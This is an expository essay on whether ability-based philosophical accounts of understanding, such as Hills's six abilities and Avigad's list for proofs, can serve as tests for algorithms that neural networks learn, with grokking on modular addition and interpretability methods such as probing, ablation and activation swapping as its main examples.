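# Ability-based accounts of understanding as tests for learned algorithms

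## Learned algorithms and the question they raise

Ability accounts of understanding hold that understanding something consists in having certain abilities, such as being able to explain it or apply it to new cases, and not only in knowing truths about it. Philosophers devised these accounts with people in mind. The accounts are now also relevant to artificial neural networks, because a network sometimes acquires a general procedure in training that nobody programmed into it, called a learned algorithm. Researchers can sometimes find this procedure inside the network, alter it, and observe the effect on the network's abilities.

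The best-studied case is a network trained on addition modulo 113, described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). This is addition on a dial with 113 marks, where 0 follows 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network received 30% of them, about 3,800 sums with their answers, but no definition of addition or rule for wrapping round the dial. It soon answered all of those sums correctly but did badly on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the same examples, it answered nearly all of the rest correctly.

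Does the network understand addition on this dial? A list of the 3,800 training sums would not help it answer the others. Treating 71 + 55 as the same sum as 55 + 71 would not help much either, since only about 30% of the missing sums appear in reverse order among the training examples. The network must therefore be using something more general.

But the answers don't show what the network has learned, and they all come from one kind of question. The network can only take in two of 113 symbols and output a third. Nobody can ask it why 55 + 71 gives 13, or what the answer would be if the numbers wrapped around at 100 instead of 113. A teacher would be unsure what a pupil had understood if the pupil got every sum right but could do nothing else with addition.

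"Addition" may not even be the right name for what such a network learns. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on tables of this kind and gave each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no order. They pointed out that, for such a network, addition modulo 96 is indistinguishable from multiplication modulo 97 with zero left out. Modulo 5, for example, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents modulo 4. The multiplication table for 1 to 4 is therefore the addition table for 0 to 3 with the symbols renamed. A network trained only on such a table learns, at most, the pattern that the two operations share.

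### What a network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, each of which uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives from the layer before. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular input are the network's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

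Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words; in the addition network there are just three, the first number, the second number and an equals sign. Each position in the sequence has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, write the work of one layer in two steps. Leaving out some technical details, with *h* for the running lists:

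*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(new) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content the head copies to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately. It expands that position's list of values into a longer one, filters the values, and compresses the result. The addition network produces its answer at the equals sign, so the four attention heads have to bring the two numbers together there before the MLP's 512 units can complete the sum.

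### Fitting the examples and learning the rule

In training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training accuracy is the share of these examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy is the share it gets right among instances of the same task, in the same format, that the researchers kept out of the training data. Test accuracy matters because a network can reach perfect training accuracy either by memorising the examples or by learning the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws this contrast for modular addition, where only the rule fills in the whole addition table.

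Training and test accuracy usually rise more or less together, but Power and colleagues found that test accuracy can rise much later. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the discovery began when one of the researchers left for a vacation and forgot to stop a training run. In the most dramatic published example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues used the name "grokking" for this change, in which a network starts to succeed on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training examples. The word comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used it for an alien form of deep understanding. The name therefore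 presupposes that the network understands, although grokking is defined only by the two accuracy curves.

Grokking does not happen with every task or every amount of data. For one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, Power and colleagues never got beyond memorisation within their training budget, even with 95% of the table. With plenty of data, the delay tends to vanish, and training and test accuracy rise together. The amount needed depends on the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a small training share, 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, as critical for the delay, while *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports the delay on the same table with half. The delay also depends on the task. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked, but on sparse parity (deciding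 whether the number of 1s in certain places is odd or even) test accuracy passed 95% at the same time as training accuracy.

So a network can learn a general algorithm without the delay. The delay is useful to researchers mainly because it lets them compare one network before and after it learns the algorithm, with the same task, examples and perfect training score.

The addition network learns in one long training run that starts from random weights. Language models also learn in two other ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a trained model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. A user puts a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words followed by their French translations, and the model continues the pattern with the next word. Whatever the model learns this way exists only in its activations, and only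 while the prompt is there.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a set of network components that carry out an identifiable computation. One of the simplest circuits supports a basic form of in-context learning. Suppose the input is A B C A B and the network should continue with C. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C now also holds information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this information to find the position after the first B and copies its token, C, into the prediction. The letters can be any tokens, including random ones. Barez and colleagues report that in a small transformer without MLPs these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour, and that disabling induction heads damages in-context learning. The mechanism is more complicated in larger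 models.

Showing that a network contains a circuit like this takes several kinds of experiment. Many studies start by decoding. Researchers record the network's activations on many inputs and train a probe, a second and usually much smaller model, to predict some property of the input from those activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

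Decoding information from a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network uses that information. A probe is itself a learner, and a powerful one may compute the information itself. For example, the activations at the first stage of the addition network record the two numbers separately. A strong enough probe with access to both could learn to add them, and would then "decode" the sum before the network had computed it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that the presence of usable information does not demonstrate its use.

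Experiments support this worry. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the positions covering the objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet replacing the activations flipped the answer. The experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the internal features a probe relied on into those that also influenced the model's output and those that did not. Disabling features in the first group changed the output far more often than disabling an equal number in the second.

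Decoding does not involve intervention, which means changing an internal part of the network to see how the output changes. The simplest intervention, called ablation, is to disable the part. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the few periodic signals on which their proposed addition algorithm depends, but improved slightly when they instead removed the other 95% of such signals. The first result is evidence that those few signals are necessary. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers leave it intact, overwrite everything outside it with activations from an unsuitable input, and check whether the behaviour persists. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes "amnesic probing", which combines ablation with decoding. Researchers delete exactly the information that a simple probe can read and measure how much worse the model does.

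Ablation shows that a part matters. It says less about what the part does, since many kinds of damage make a network worse. A more telling intervention is to swap internal states between two runs. Suppose a researcher believes that certain activations carry the first number in a sum. She runs the network on 3 + 4 and on 10 + 4, takes those activations from the second run, and inserts them into the first. If she is right, the answer should move from 7 to 14, and a merely broken network would be very unlikely to land on 14. One common measure of success is

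(score after the swap − original score) ÷ (donor run's score − original score),

which is near 1 when the swap carries over most of the donor run's behaviour and near 0 when it does almost nothing.

Researchers can also edit a state without a donor. A team at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge, as Beckmann and Queloz recount.

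Even a careful combination of these methods rarely yields a complete account. Networks often have redundant routes to the same answer, so disabling one may do little harm even if the network normally relies on it. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is seldom compact, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. They add that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. Evidence of what a circuit does in one task should therefore not count as evidence that it does the same in another, which has to be tested separately.

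### From a circuit to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Philosophical Studies* that such findings can justify talk of understanding. They take understanding to be the grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds, each with its own form of internal organisation. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing, as when a single internal feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge however it is described. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and can keep track of facts that change. A model reaches principled understanding, the highest kind, when it stops relying on memorised facts and uses a compact circuit to produce them all from one principle. They think the induction circuit falls short of this because it is general but does not unify a body of facts. Their main example of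 principled understanding is the network that learned addition modulo 113.

If the circuit exists and does the adding, it explains how the network can answer sums it was not trained on. A person who can do this can usually also say why the answer is right, work out what would change on a different dial, and recognise the same sum in a question about the time of day. A teacher can therefore test one of these abilities and reasonably assume the rest. The methods above do not justify the same assumption about a network, and Beckmann and Queloz themselves warn that behaviour which justifies crediting a human with understanding may not justify it for a language model. Experiments on each circuit are needed to find out which of these abilities come with it.

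## Understanding why something is so, as a set of abilities

A researcher needs a list of the abilities that make up understanding before testing a network for them. *Understanding Why* (*Noûs*, 2015), by the philosopher Alison Hills, has the most detailed list. The article is about understanding why something is so, such as why a house burned down, which philosophers distinguish from understanding a whole subject, such as computer science.

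Much of the debate concerns a story about a house fire that the philosopher Duncan Pritchard introduced. In the version Sullivan (2017) gives in *Understanding*, a man comes home to find his house in flames, and the fire marshal explains that a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked and caught fire. The man already knows roughly how such batteries work, so he now understands why his house burned down. He tells his young daughter only that it burned down because old batteries caught fire. This is true and she has good reason to trust him, so she knows the cause. But she has seen batteries in many household items, and none of them ever started a fire. She cannot say how these did, or what would have prevented it. Most philosophers who discuss the case conclude that she does not understand why the house burned down.

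### Hills's six abilities

Let *p* be the fact that the house burned down, and *q* the reason, that the batteries sparked in their box. Hills's account first requires that a person who understands why *p* correctly believe that *p* because *q*. The daughter meets this requirement, but according to Hills she doesn't grasp the relationship between *p* and *q*. For Hills, to grasp a relationship is to have it "under your control". This control consists of six abilities that a person can exercise at will, all of which the father has.

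| Ability | The father and the fire |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | He follows the marshal's account: the batteries still held some charge, and a spark from them lit the cardboard. |
| Explain in one's own words why *p* | He tells his insurer what happened without repeating the marshal's sentences. |
| Conclude that *p*, or probably *p*, from the information that *q* | If he had heard only that the batteries were sparking in a cardboard box, he could have concluded that the house was probably on fire. |
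| Do the same in a similar case: given a slightly different reason, *q′*, conclude that the matching fact, *p′*, is true or probably true | A friend's old 9-volt batteries are sparking in a drawer full of newspaper. He concludes that the drawer will probably catch fire. |
| Give the right explanation, *q*, from the information that *p* | He looks at the burned house and the marshal's evidence and names the batteries, not the cooker. |
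| Give the right explanation, *q′*, from the information that *p′* | The friend's drawer does catch fire, and once he hears what was in it he can say why. |

Hills thinks that a person can have all the relevant knowledge without these abilities. Someone might read in a book that Tibbles is a cat and a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat, yet be unable to make the connection for herself. Grimm discusses another of Hills's examples in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A person accepts on good authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, but has no answer when asked about fish or about animals that live in better conditions.

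The inferences on the list can be implicit. Hills says that a person who concludes *p* from *q* need not think of *q* as the basis for her conclusion, or even be aware of it. A network could therefore have these inferential abilities without writing out any reasoning. Explaining does require some means of expression, but not necessarily much detail. For Hills, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. An answer to why a woman picked a blue box, for example, might mention what she wanted or what happened in her brain.

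A fair test of reasoning from effects to causes has to supply the information on which the right explanation depends. Drawers catch fire for many reasons, so nobody could name the batteries as the cause if told only that a drawer had caught fire.

It is also unclear which cases count as "similar". For the addition network, 55 + 72 is clearly similar to 55 + 71. But a question about the time of day that uses the same sum is a new setting, and a network might get every unseen sum right and still fail there. The wording of the list leaves open whether that failure would matter, so a test should report results for unseen cases and new settings separately.

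### What-if questions

The father can also say what would have happened if he had put tape over the tops of the batteries. Such questions are central to James Woodward's 2003 theory of causal explanation. According to Woodward, an explanation has to show how the outcome would have changed if its causes had been different. The relevant changes are those somebody could make from outside, by altering the cause without affecting the outcome by any other route.

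The length of a flagpole's shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so with the sun at 45° a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Anyone who knows the angle can calculate either length from the other. Khalifa points out in *EMU Defended* that the calculation from shadow to height is sound but does not explain the height. On Woodward's theory, this is because changing the shadow would not change the height. Shining a lamp on the far end of the shadow would shorten it but leave the pole as tall as before, whereas sawing two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow to 8 metres.

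A network that had learned to calculate a pole's shadow from its height, and its height from its shadow, would answer every ordinary question about them correctly, whether or not it had learned which depends on the other. What-if questions about the saw and the lamp could show whether it had. Hills's account includes a belief condition, which requires a person who understands to believe that the height is the reason for the shadow. But it is hard to establish whether a small network believes this, and what-if questions avoid the problem, at least for networks whose inputs can express them.

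Interventions on a network cannot replace such questions. When researchers disable a component and the answers go wrong, they learn how the network behaves without it, but not whether the network can work out what would happen to the shadow if the pole were shorter.

Grimm uses the what-if criterion to defend an idea at least as old as Aristotle, that understanding why something happened is knowing its cause. He thinks philosophers have mostly misdescribed this knowledge as knowledge of a proposition of the form "*p* because of *q*", which the child in the fire story has. Grimm compares her to someone who reads on a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. Even if a reliable friend adds that this is a necessary truth, that person may accept it without seeing that the sum could not have come out any other way. Similarly, knowing a cause in the sense that gives understanding means seeing how certain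 changes would lead, or fail to lead, to others. In a passage Sullivan quotes, Grimm writes that a person who sees this will "characteristically" be able to answer a variety of what-if questions.

The word "characteristically" allows for exceptions, such as someone who sees how the cause and effect are related but cannot speak. This suggests that answers to what-if questions are a reliable sign of understanding rather than the understanding itself. But Grimm also calls the seeing a kind of ability, so his view remains close to Hills's.

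### Recognising consequences without calculating

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, working partly with Dennis Dieks, proposed that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding why a particular thing happens. For Strevens, to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, while to understand a theory is to be able to construct, or at least grasp, a range of explanations that use the theory.

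According to the kinetic theory, a gas in a sealed container consists of many moving molecules, whose collisions with the walls produce the pressure. Someone who understands the theory can say at once that heating the gas will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student who has only the formula can calculate that the pressure rises by 10% when the temperature goes from 300 to 330 kelvin, but may not know why.

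According to *EMU and inference* (Newman, 2013), de Regt explains understanding a phenomenon in terms of understanding a theory. A person understands a phenomenon if she knows how to explain it using an intelligible theory, which is roughly one she can use. De Regt's example is a student who has memorised Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of moving air to its pressure, and knows all the background facts, but cannot use them to explain the flight of a jet.

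The criterion cannot apply literally to a network, because a network produces every output by calculation, but its point still applies. A network might carry out a learned procedure perfectly in each case without having access to general facts about what the procedure will produce, such as which quantity rises when another does. Exact answers to individual problems, however many are correct, are therefore poor evidence of that kind of understanding.

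### Whether knowledge is enough

All these accounts rely on examples of people who know the cause but lack the abilities. Their critics hold that understanding consists in knowledge, so two people who differ in understanding must differ in what they know.

One way to defend this is to question how much the child in the fire story knows. Grimm suggests that a child who hears that the cause was "faulty wiring", as in Pritchard's original story, may not understand the words well enough to believe the explanation. She would then fail even Hills's belief condition. Paulina Sliwa, whom Sullivan also quotes, thinks instead that the child understands a little, and that her parent understands better because the parent knows more about why the house burned down. Amber Riaz describes full understanding as "hyper-knowledge": knowing why *p*, knowing the same for slightly different situations, and knowing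 why the differences matter.

In 2012, Kareem Khalifa proposed that anything philosophers want to say about scientific understanding is already covered by what they say about knowing explanations. On what he calls the explanatory model of understanding, a person understands why *p* if and only if there is some *q* such that she knows that *q* explains *p*. She has to know that *p* and *q* are true, and she has to know the correct explanatory link between them. Khalifa argued that if de Regt's student lacks only some skill in deduction, we can say so without a theory of understanding.

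Newman responded to the challenge by describing three groups of people who hear the same explanation of why aeroplanes fly. The explanation is that a wing is curved on top and flat underneath, so air passes above and below it at different speeds, and the greater pressure underneath holds the plane up. This is a simplification, since some aerobatic planes have wings of the same shape on both sides and fly well upside down. Newman's four-year-old daughter knows what the words mean, can memorise the sentences and believes them, but when he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she just stares at him. His philosophy students have forgotten most of their physics, but they see how a difference in pressure produces lift and recognise that hang-gliders work the same way. They cannot work out what would happen if the wing were twice as large, but some students with more physics can.

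Newman thinks that the philosophy students understand the explanation and his daughter does not, although she knows it. She lacks abilities that the students have, and these go beyond logic. The students have to pick out the properties of the wing that are responsible for the lift and recognise those properties in a different object. Newman makes the same point about logic itself. A student can know that the rules permit a step from "not both A and B" to "if A, then not B" without seeing that the two statements are equivalent. Newman considers the physics students' problem-solving more than understanding requires, and he criticises de Regt and Grimm for demanding it. The criticism does not fit de Regt well, since he explicitly does not require exact calculation.

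Khalifa replied that he had never denied abilities a role, since knowing anything takes cognitive abilities such as perception, memory and inference. He claims that understanding takes no abilities beyond the reliable ones involved in knowing a correct explanation. In the hang-glider case, the philosophy students simply know one more explanation than the child does, that a difference in pressure also keeps hang-gliders up. They may also know more about the link between pressure and flight, including which properties of the wing produce it.

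The appeal to one more explanation is unconvincing, because the child could memorise the sentence about hang-gliders too and would then be stuck at the next example. Grimm mentions Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise, which describes the general difficulty. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument, and accepts as a further premise that they imply the conclusion, but still will not draw it. Adding facts does not help someone who never draws inferences from them. Khalifa's point about abilities is a better reply, because he can then say that knowing an explanation properly already involves the ability to reason with it. But then he and Newman both expect someone who understands to be able to handle the hang-glider example.

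They still differ in how they explain a failure. If a subject fails on hang-gliders because it lacks a piece of knowledge, supplying that knowledge should solve the problem, but if it lacks an ability, it may learn the new fact and do no better on the next case. Researchers can test this in a network by fine-tuning it on the missing facts and checking whether it also improves on related cases left out of the fine-tuning.

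### Knowing how and knowing that

Hills and several others infer that because understanding involves abilities, it is a kind of know-how and therefore more than knowledge of facts. Sullivan accepts that the abilities are part of understanding but rejects the inference. She thinks it confuses different things called "ability".

A beginner at a potter's wheel may make a vase by luck. She was able to make a vase on that occasion, but she lacks the ability to make vases, which would mean succeeding reliably even when, for example, the clay has air bubbles in it. Some reliable abilities are abilities to form true beliefs, such as a driver's ability to see that a light is red or a detective's ability to tell which sources to trust. Others are practical and involve the body, such as a potter's ability to centre the clay. Ordinary knowledge of facts depends on abilities to form true beliefs, and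 nobody infers from this that such knowledge is know-how.

Sullivan argues that all six of Hills's abilities belong with the detective's, not the potter's. Following and giving explanations is mostly a matter of language. The daughter in the story could tell a friend that 9-volt batteries are made differently and sometimes spark, but she would shrug if asked why the difference makes them spark. Drawing a conclusion from a reason is a judgment like the detective's. Sullivan says that dealing with similar cases requires nothing extra because reliable abilities already extend to them, just as a person who can drive on one motorway can drive on another.

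If Sullivan is right about the potter, a single correct answer shows very little, and a test needs many answers under varied conditions. Measuring accuracy on thousands of unseen sums does this for one kind of variation. Sullivan also separates understanding from performance, saying that a person can understand why one step of a proof follows from another without being able to complete the proof. So a network's success or failure at a task does not settle whether it understands why the answers are right.

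Her claim that similar cases require nothing extra is less convincing. The daughter's belief about the fire is reliable, because if matches had caused it, her father would have told her so and she would have believed him. But this reliability depends on her father and the marshal, and it doesn't help her work out whether a different type of battery would have caused a fire. So a person can reliably know a cause without being able to reason about similar cases.

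Defenders of ability accounts can add that using an ability is different from acquiring one. The daughter used abilities she already had, to follow speech and to judge whom to trust, and gained a true belief. Her father gained a new ability, because since the fire he can work out which other boxes of batteries are dangerous. Whether someone knows something depends on how she came to believe it, while whether she understands it depends on what she can now do. Hills therefore allows that someone can come to understand something through a kind of luck that would rule out knowledge, such as happening to pick up the one accurate book on a shelf of bad ones.

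An ability-based test makes networks easier to assess because it concerns what a network can do after training. Nobody has to decide whether adjusting weights to reduce errors is a respectable way of arriving at beliefs. Comparing a network before and after grokking shows that it has gained one of the six abilities on Hills's list.

### When an ability is missing

If the abilities constitute understanding, as Hills holds, then anyone who reliably has them understands, and no further discovery could show otherwise. If they are only evidence of something else, such as Grimm's seeing or Khalifa's knowledge of an explanation, then a subject could pass the tests without understanding, or understand and still fail them for an irrelevant reason.

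Researchers have a reason to look inside a network whether the abilities constitute understanding or are only evidence of it. An ability covers far more cases than anyone can test, and a circuit can indicate how far the ability extends and where it will fail. If the abilities are only evidence, the circuit may also show whether the right answers come from a grasp of the reasons or from something else. Whether one circuit has to support all the abilities is a separate question.

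On Hills's account, a person who lacks any one of the six abilities does not understand. Sullivan says this view demands more know-how than any other. Pritchard and Grimm also think that a person who understands must be able to answer questions and give explanations, but they do not explicitly endorse the whole list. Sliwa thinks that understanding comes in degrees, so on that view a person who lacks one ability might only understand less.

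An inability to give explanations is easier to excuse than the lack of any other ability in the set. Hills herself discusses the objection that a creature without language might understand things. Sullivan finds this plausible, since such a creature can also know things without being able to answer questions about them. Newman cites psychological studies in which children often seemed to understand things they could not explain back. Peter Lipton argued that people can understand without having an explanation at all, for instance when a planetarium shows them why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, answers that explanation is still the ideal, and that philosophers should judge other kinds of understanding by how closely they match what a good, correct explanation provides. On that view, someone who cannot explain something may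 have some understanding of it, but not full understanding.

An explanation is good evidence of understanding only if the person can also apply it to a case it did not mention. Newman counts requests to state a view "in your own words" among the questions that test only factual knowledge, and the daughter can give a short explanation of the fire but be unable to answer the next question about it.

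The ability to reason about similar cases is much harder to do without. The daughter in Newman's example fails to reason correctly about hang-gliders, and the meat-eater in Hills's example fails to do so about fish. These failures are the main reason for denying that they understand. Philosophers who think that understanding is knowledge would at least agree that they understand very little. The same applies to a network that cannot generalize beyond its training examples. The addition network can generalize, and its failure to explain its answers does not count against it, because it can output only 113 symbols. A language model can output explanations, so failing to explain its answers would count against it.

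## Understanding mathematics as a set of abilities

The father in the fire story can say what would have happened if he had put tape over the batteries. Such questions are harder to ask about arithmetic. On a dial with 113 marks, 55 + 71 gives 13, and nobody can change that the way someone can saw two metres off a flagpole. Asking people to imagine that the sum came out differently does not help either. On the standard theory of conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, any sentence of the form "if this impossible thing were so, then ..." is true whatever comes after "then", so every answer would be right.

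Mathematicians instead change the problem by altering a hypothesis, an operation or the modulus (here, the number of marks on the dial), and work out what still holds. With 100 marks, 55 + 71 gives 26, but the order of the two numbers still makes no difference and adding 0 still changes nothing. If subtraction replaces addition on the original 113-mark dial, the order does matter, since 71 − 55 gives 16 but 55 − 71 gives 97. A less obvious effect is that doubling always takes different numbers to different marks when there are 113 marks, but not when there are 100. Because 100 is even, 3 and 53 both double to 6.

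These questions have definite answers, but someone who knows only a list of sums cannot work them out. A person's answers show which conditions they think a result depends on, just as their answers to what-if questions about causes show what they think a fire or a shadow depends on.

### Avigad's list

Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher of mathematics, included the ability to answer such questions in a list of eleven abilities in "Understanding Proofs" (2008). Hamami and Morris (2024) quote the list in *Understanding in mathematics*. Someone who understands a proof may be able to defend each step and fill in gaps, give an overview, restate the proof in more or less abstract terms, pick out the key steps, and explain why those steps were to be expected. She may be able to give examples of what the proof describes, relate it to the proof of a simpler theorem, generalise it, calculate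 something whose existence the theorem establishes, and connect the proof to a diagram. She may also be able to say where the proof uses each hypothesis, and what goes wrong without it.

A small theorem that Hamami and Morris use for another purpose shows what this last ability involves. If *n* is a whole number, then *n*² + 3*n* is even. The proof treats even and odd numbers separately:

if *n* = 2*k*, then *n*² + 3*n* = 2(2*k*² + 3*k*)

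if *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n*² + 3*n* = 2(2*k*² + 5*k* + 2)

We can prove that *n*² + 3*n* is even for every whole number *n* by substituting 2*k* and then 2*k* + 1 for *n*, and checking that both results are twice a whole number. If the 3 is changed to a 5, a student who can only check algebra has to start again. A student who has noticed that *n*² and 3*n* are either both even or both odd can say at once that *n*² + 5*n* is also always even. She can also say that *n*² + 4*n* is not, because 1² + 4 × 1 = 5.

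Hills requires all six of her abilities, but Avigad's list is open-ended, and a person who understands a proof might have any of the abilities on it. His main argument is about what people mean when they say that someone understands something. In a passage that Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) quote in *The Mark of Understanding*, he imagines telling someone that his friend Paolo understands group theory. Group theory is the study of operations that share certain properties with addition on a dial, such as that every step can be undone. If asked what he meant, Avigad would reply that Paolo can define a group, recognise examples, apply the standard theorems and solve the exercises in an elementary textbook.

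His later work extends the idea beyond proofs. *Understanding, formal verification, and the philosophy of mathematics* (2010) connects it with software that helps people build fully formal proofs. His April 2026 chapter, *Mathematical Understanding*, applies it to definitions, diagrams, concepts and whole theories. Avigad describes knowledge as a stock of definitions, theorems and proofs, and understanding as what enables people to use that stock and add to it. In his view, understanding a concept means having a bundle of abilities, which is vague and varies with the context, since we expect less of a student than of an expert.

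On Avigad's account, people can exercise the same ability using different procedures. Someone may recognise that a statement about whole numbers is a special case of a general result in algebra, and for Avigad the understanding lies in being able to recognise this, whatever procedure they use. Abilities can also depend on one another. For example, adding multi-digit numbers requires adding single digits and keeping track of place value.

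He concludes that a theory of mathematical understanding can ignore how a student, a computer program or a neural network implements the abilities. On this view, researchers would look inside a network only to find out which abilities it has.

### The feeling of insight

Understanding often comes with a feeling that something has fallen into place. Avigad gives an example that goes back to the ancient mathematician Diophantus. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is one too, since it equals 8² + 1². This always happens, and one way to prove it is to multiply out the brackets and rearrange:

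(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this, but the check doesn't explain why the result is true. Another proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*), which equals *a*² + *b*². A correct calculation stays correct when every *i* is replaced by −*i*, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. If two numbers are sums of two squares, they are norms, so their product is also a norm and therefore a sum of two squares.

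Avigad says that this proof gives even experts a warm feeling, which he treats as a sign that a theory of understanding has something to explain. An ability account can explain the feeling by what the reader can now do. If someone replaces *a*² + *b*² with *a*² + 2*b*², she can replace *i* with a square root of −2 and see that the theorem still holds. If someone asks about three squares, she can see that the same argument isn't available. The theorem fails for three squares, because 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (5 is 2² + 1² + 0²) but their product, 15, is not.

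Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a simpler case in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another tries to find the rule, then exclaims, "Now I can go on!" The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 may have occurred to him, he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may simply write 41 without any particular thought. Wittgenstein argued that none of these experiences is the understanding, since the formula could occur to someone who does not know how to use it. The circumstances entitle the man to his exclamation, for example that he has learned algebra and used such formulas before. Wittgenstein wrote that the grammar of "understands" is closely related to that of "can".

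He also saw a difficulty in testing the ability. A pupil taught to add 2 gets every number right up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both the teacher's rule and his own. Researchers can check the addition network on every entry in its table, so they would notice a similar deviation, but most tasks have too many cases to check them all.

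### Abilities as the mark of understanding

Avigad's argument rests largely on how people talk. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove argue directly that understanding consists of abilities rather than feelings or mental states. They hold that a subject understands something if she has enough of the abilities appropriate to it in the context.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove argue against equating understanding with a feeling, since people can understand something without any special feeling and can have the feeling when they are mistaken. Psychologists have found that people overestimate both how much they knew in the past and how likely they are to be correct now. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove accept that the feeling may still be useful as a motive or a rough guide.

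They give two reasons for not defining understanding as having the right mental states. First, nobody can observe another person's mental states except through what that person does. If understanding geometry consisted in having the right picture in mind, only Euclid could have known whether he understood it, and he might have been wrong about the picture. Second, nobody can say which mental states are the right ones without mentioning abilities. If researchers discovered that an outstanding geometer had quite different mental states from everyone else, they would add hers to the list of good ones rather than conclude that she didn't understand geometry.

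The argument from observation is much weaker for neural networks, because researchers can record and change any activation, but the argument about which states are the right ones still applies. A pattern of activity in a network represents the number 55 in any useful sense only if the network can use it, for example to add 55 to 71. The experiments that swap activations between runs test whether the network can do this.

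An obvious objection is that a pupil can get a sum right without understanding it, by luck, from memory, or by blindly following a rule. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that a pupil who understands differs in what they would do in other circumstances. A lucky guesser soon fails when the numbers change. Someone who has memorised the answers fails when the teacher asks for an explanation, a practical application or the source of a mistake. They think the only thing wrong with rote success is that it is so narrow. The same point could explain why a pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, since it does nothing with numbers except calculate.

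This reply works only if a test includes different kinds of question. A network that stored the whole addition table would get every sum right, and testing it on more sums would not show that it had only a table.

Avigad's remarks on artificial intelligence also bear on what researchers can learn by looking inside a network. He describes a symbolic tradition, in which programmers supply explicit rules and representations, and understanding means having algorithms and rules of thumb that make hard problems manageable. In the neural tradition, a system acquires its representations from experience, and understanding means recognising patterns and promising strategies. Symbolic programs get lost because the number of possible steps grows so fast. Neural systems are good at suggesting a direction but, he writes, less good at getting the details right. An early system called "Draft, Sketch, and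 Prove" combined the two approaches by having a language model sketch a proof and a symbolic program fill in the details.

Avigad thinks that a theory of understanding needs both perspectives, and that explaining how precise rules emerge from experience is an open philosophical problem. Grokking is a small instance of this problem. His claim that the rules in a neural network are impossible to describe explicitly is too strong, because Nanda and colleagues described the rule their network had learned for addition and tested the description by intervening on the network.

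### Reconstructing the plan of a proof

Hamami and Morris start from the mathematician Henri Poincaré's complaint that people can check every step of a proof and still not understand why the steps come in that order. They propose that someone understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct its plan. The plan is a tree of intentions. At the root is the intention to prove the theorem, which branches into intentions to prove simpler things, and so on down to single inferences. In the proof about *n*² + 3*n*, the first branching is the decision to treat even and odd numbers separately. The reader has to identify these branchings and work out for herself why each was a sensible choice.

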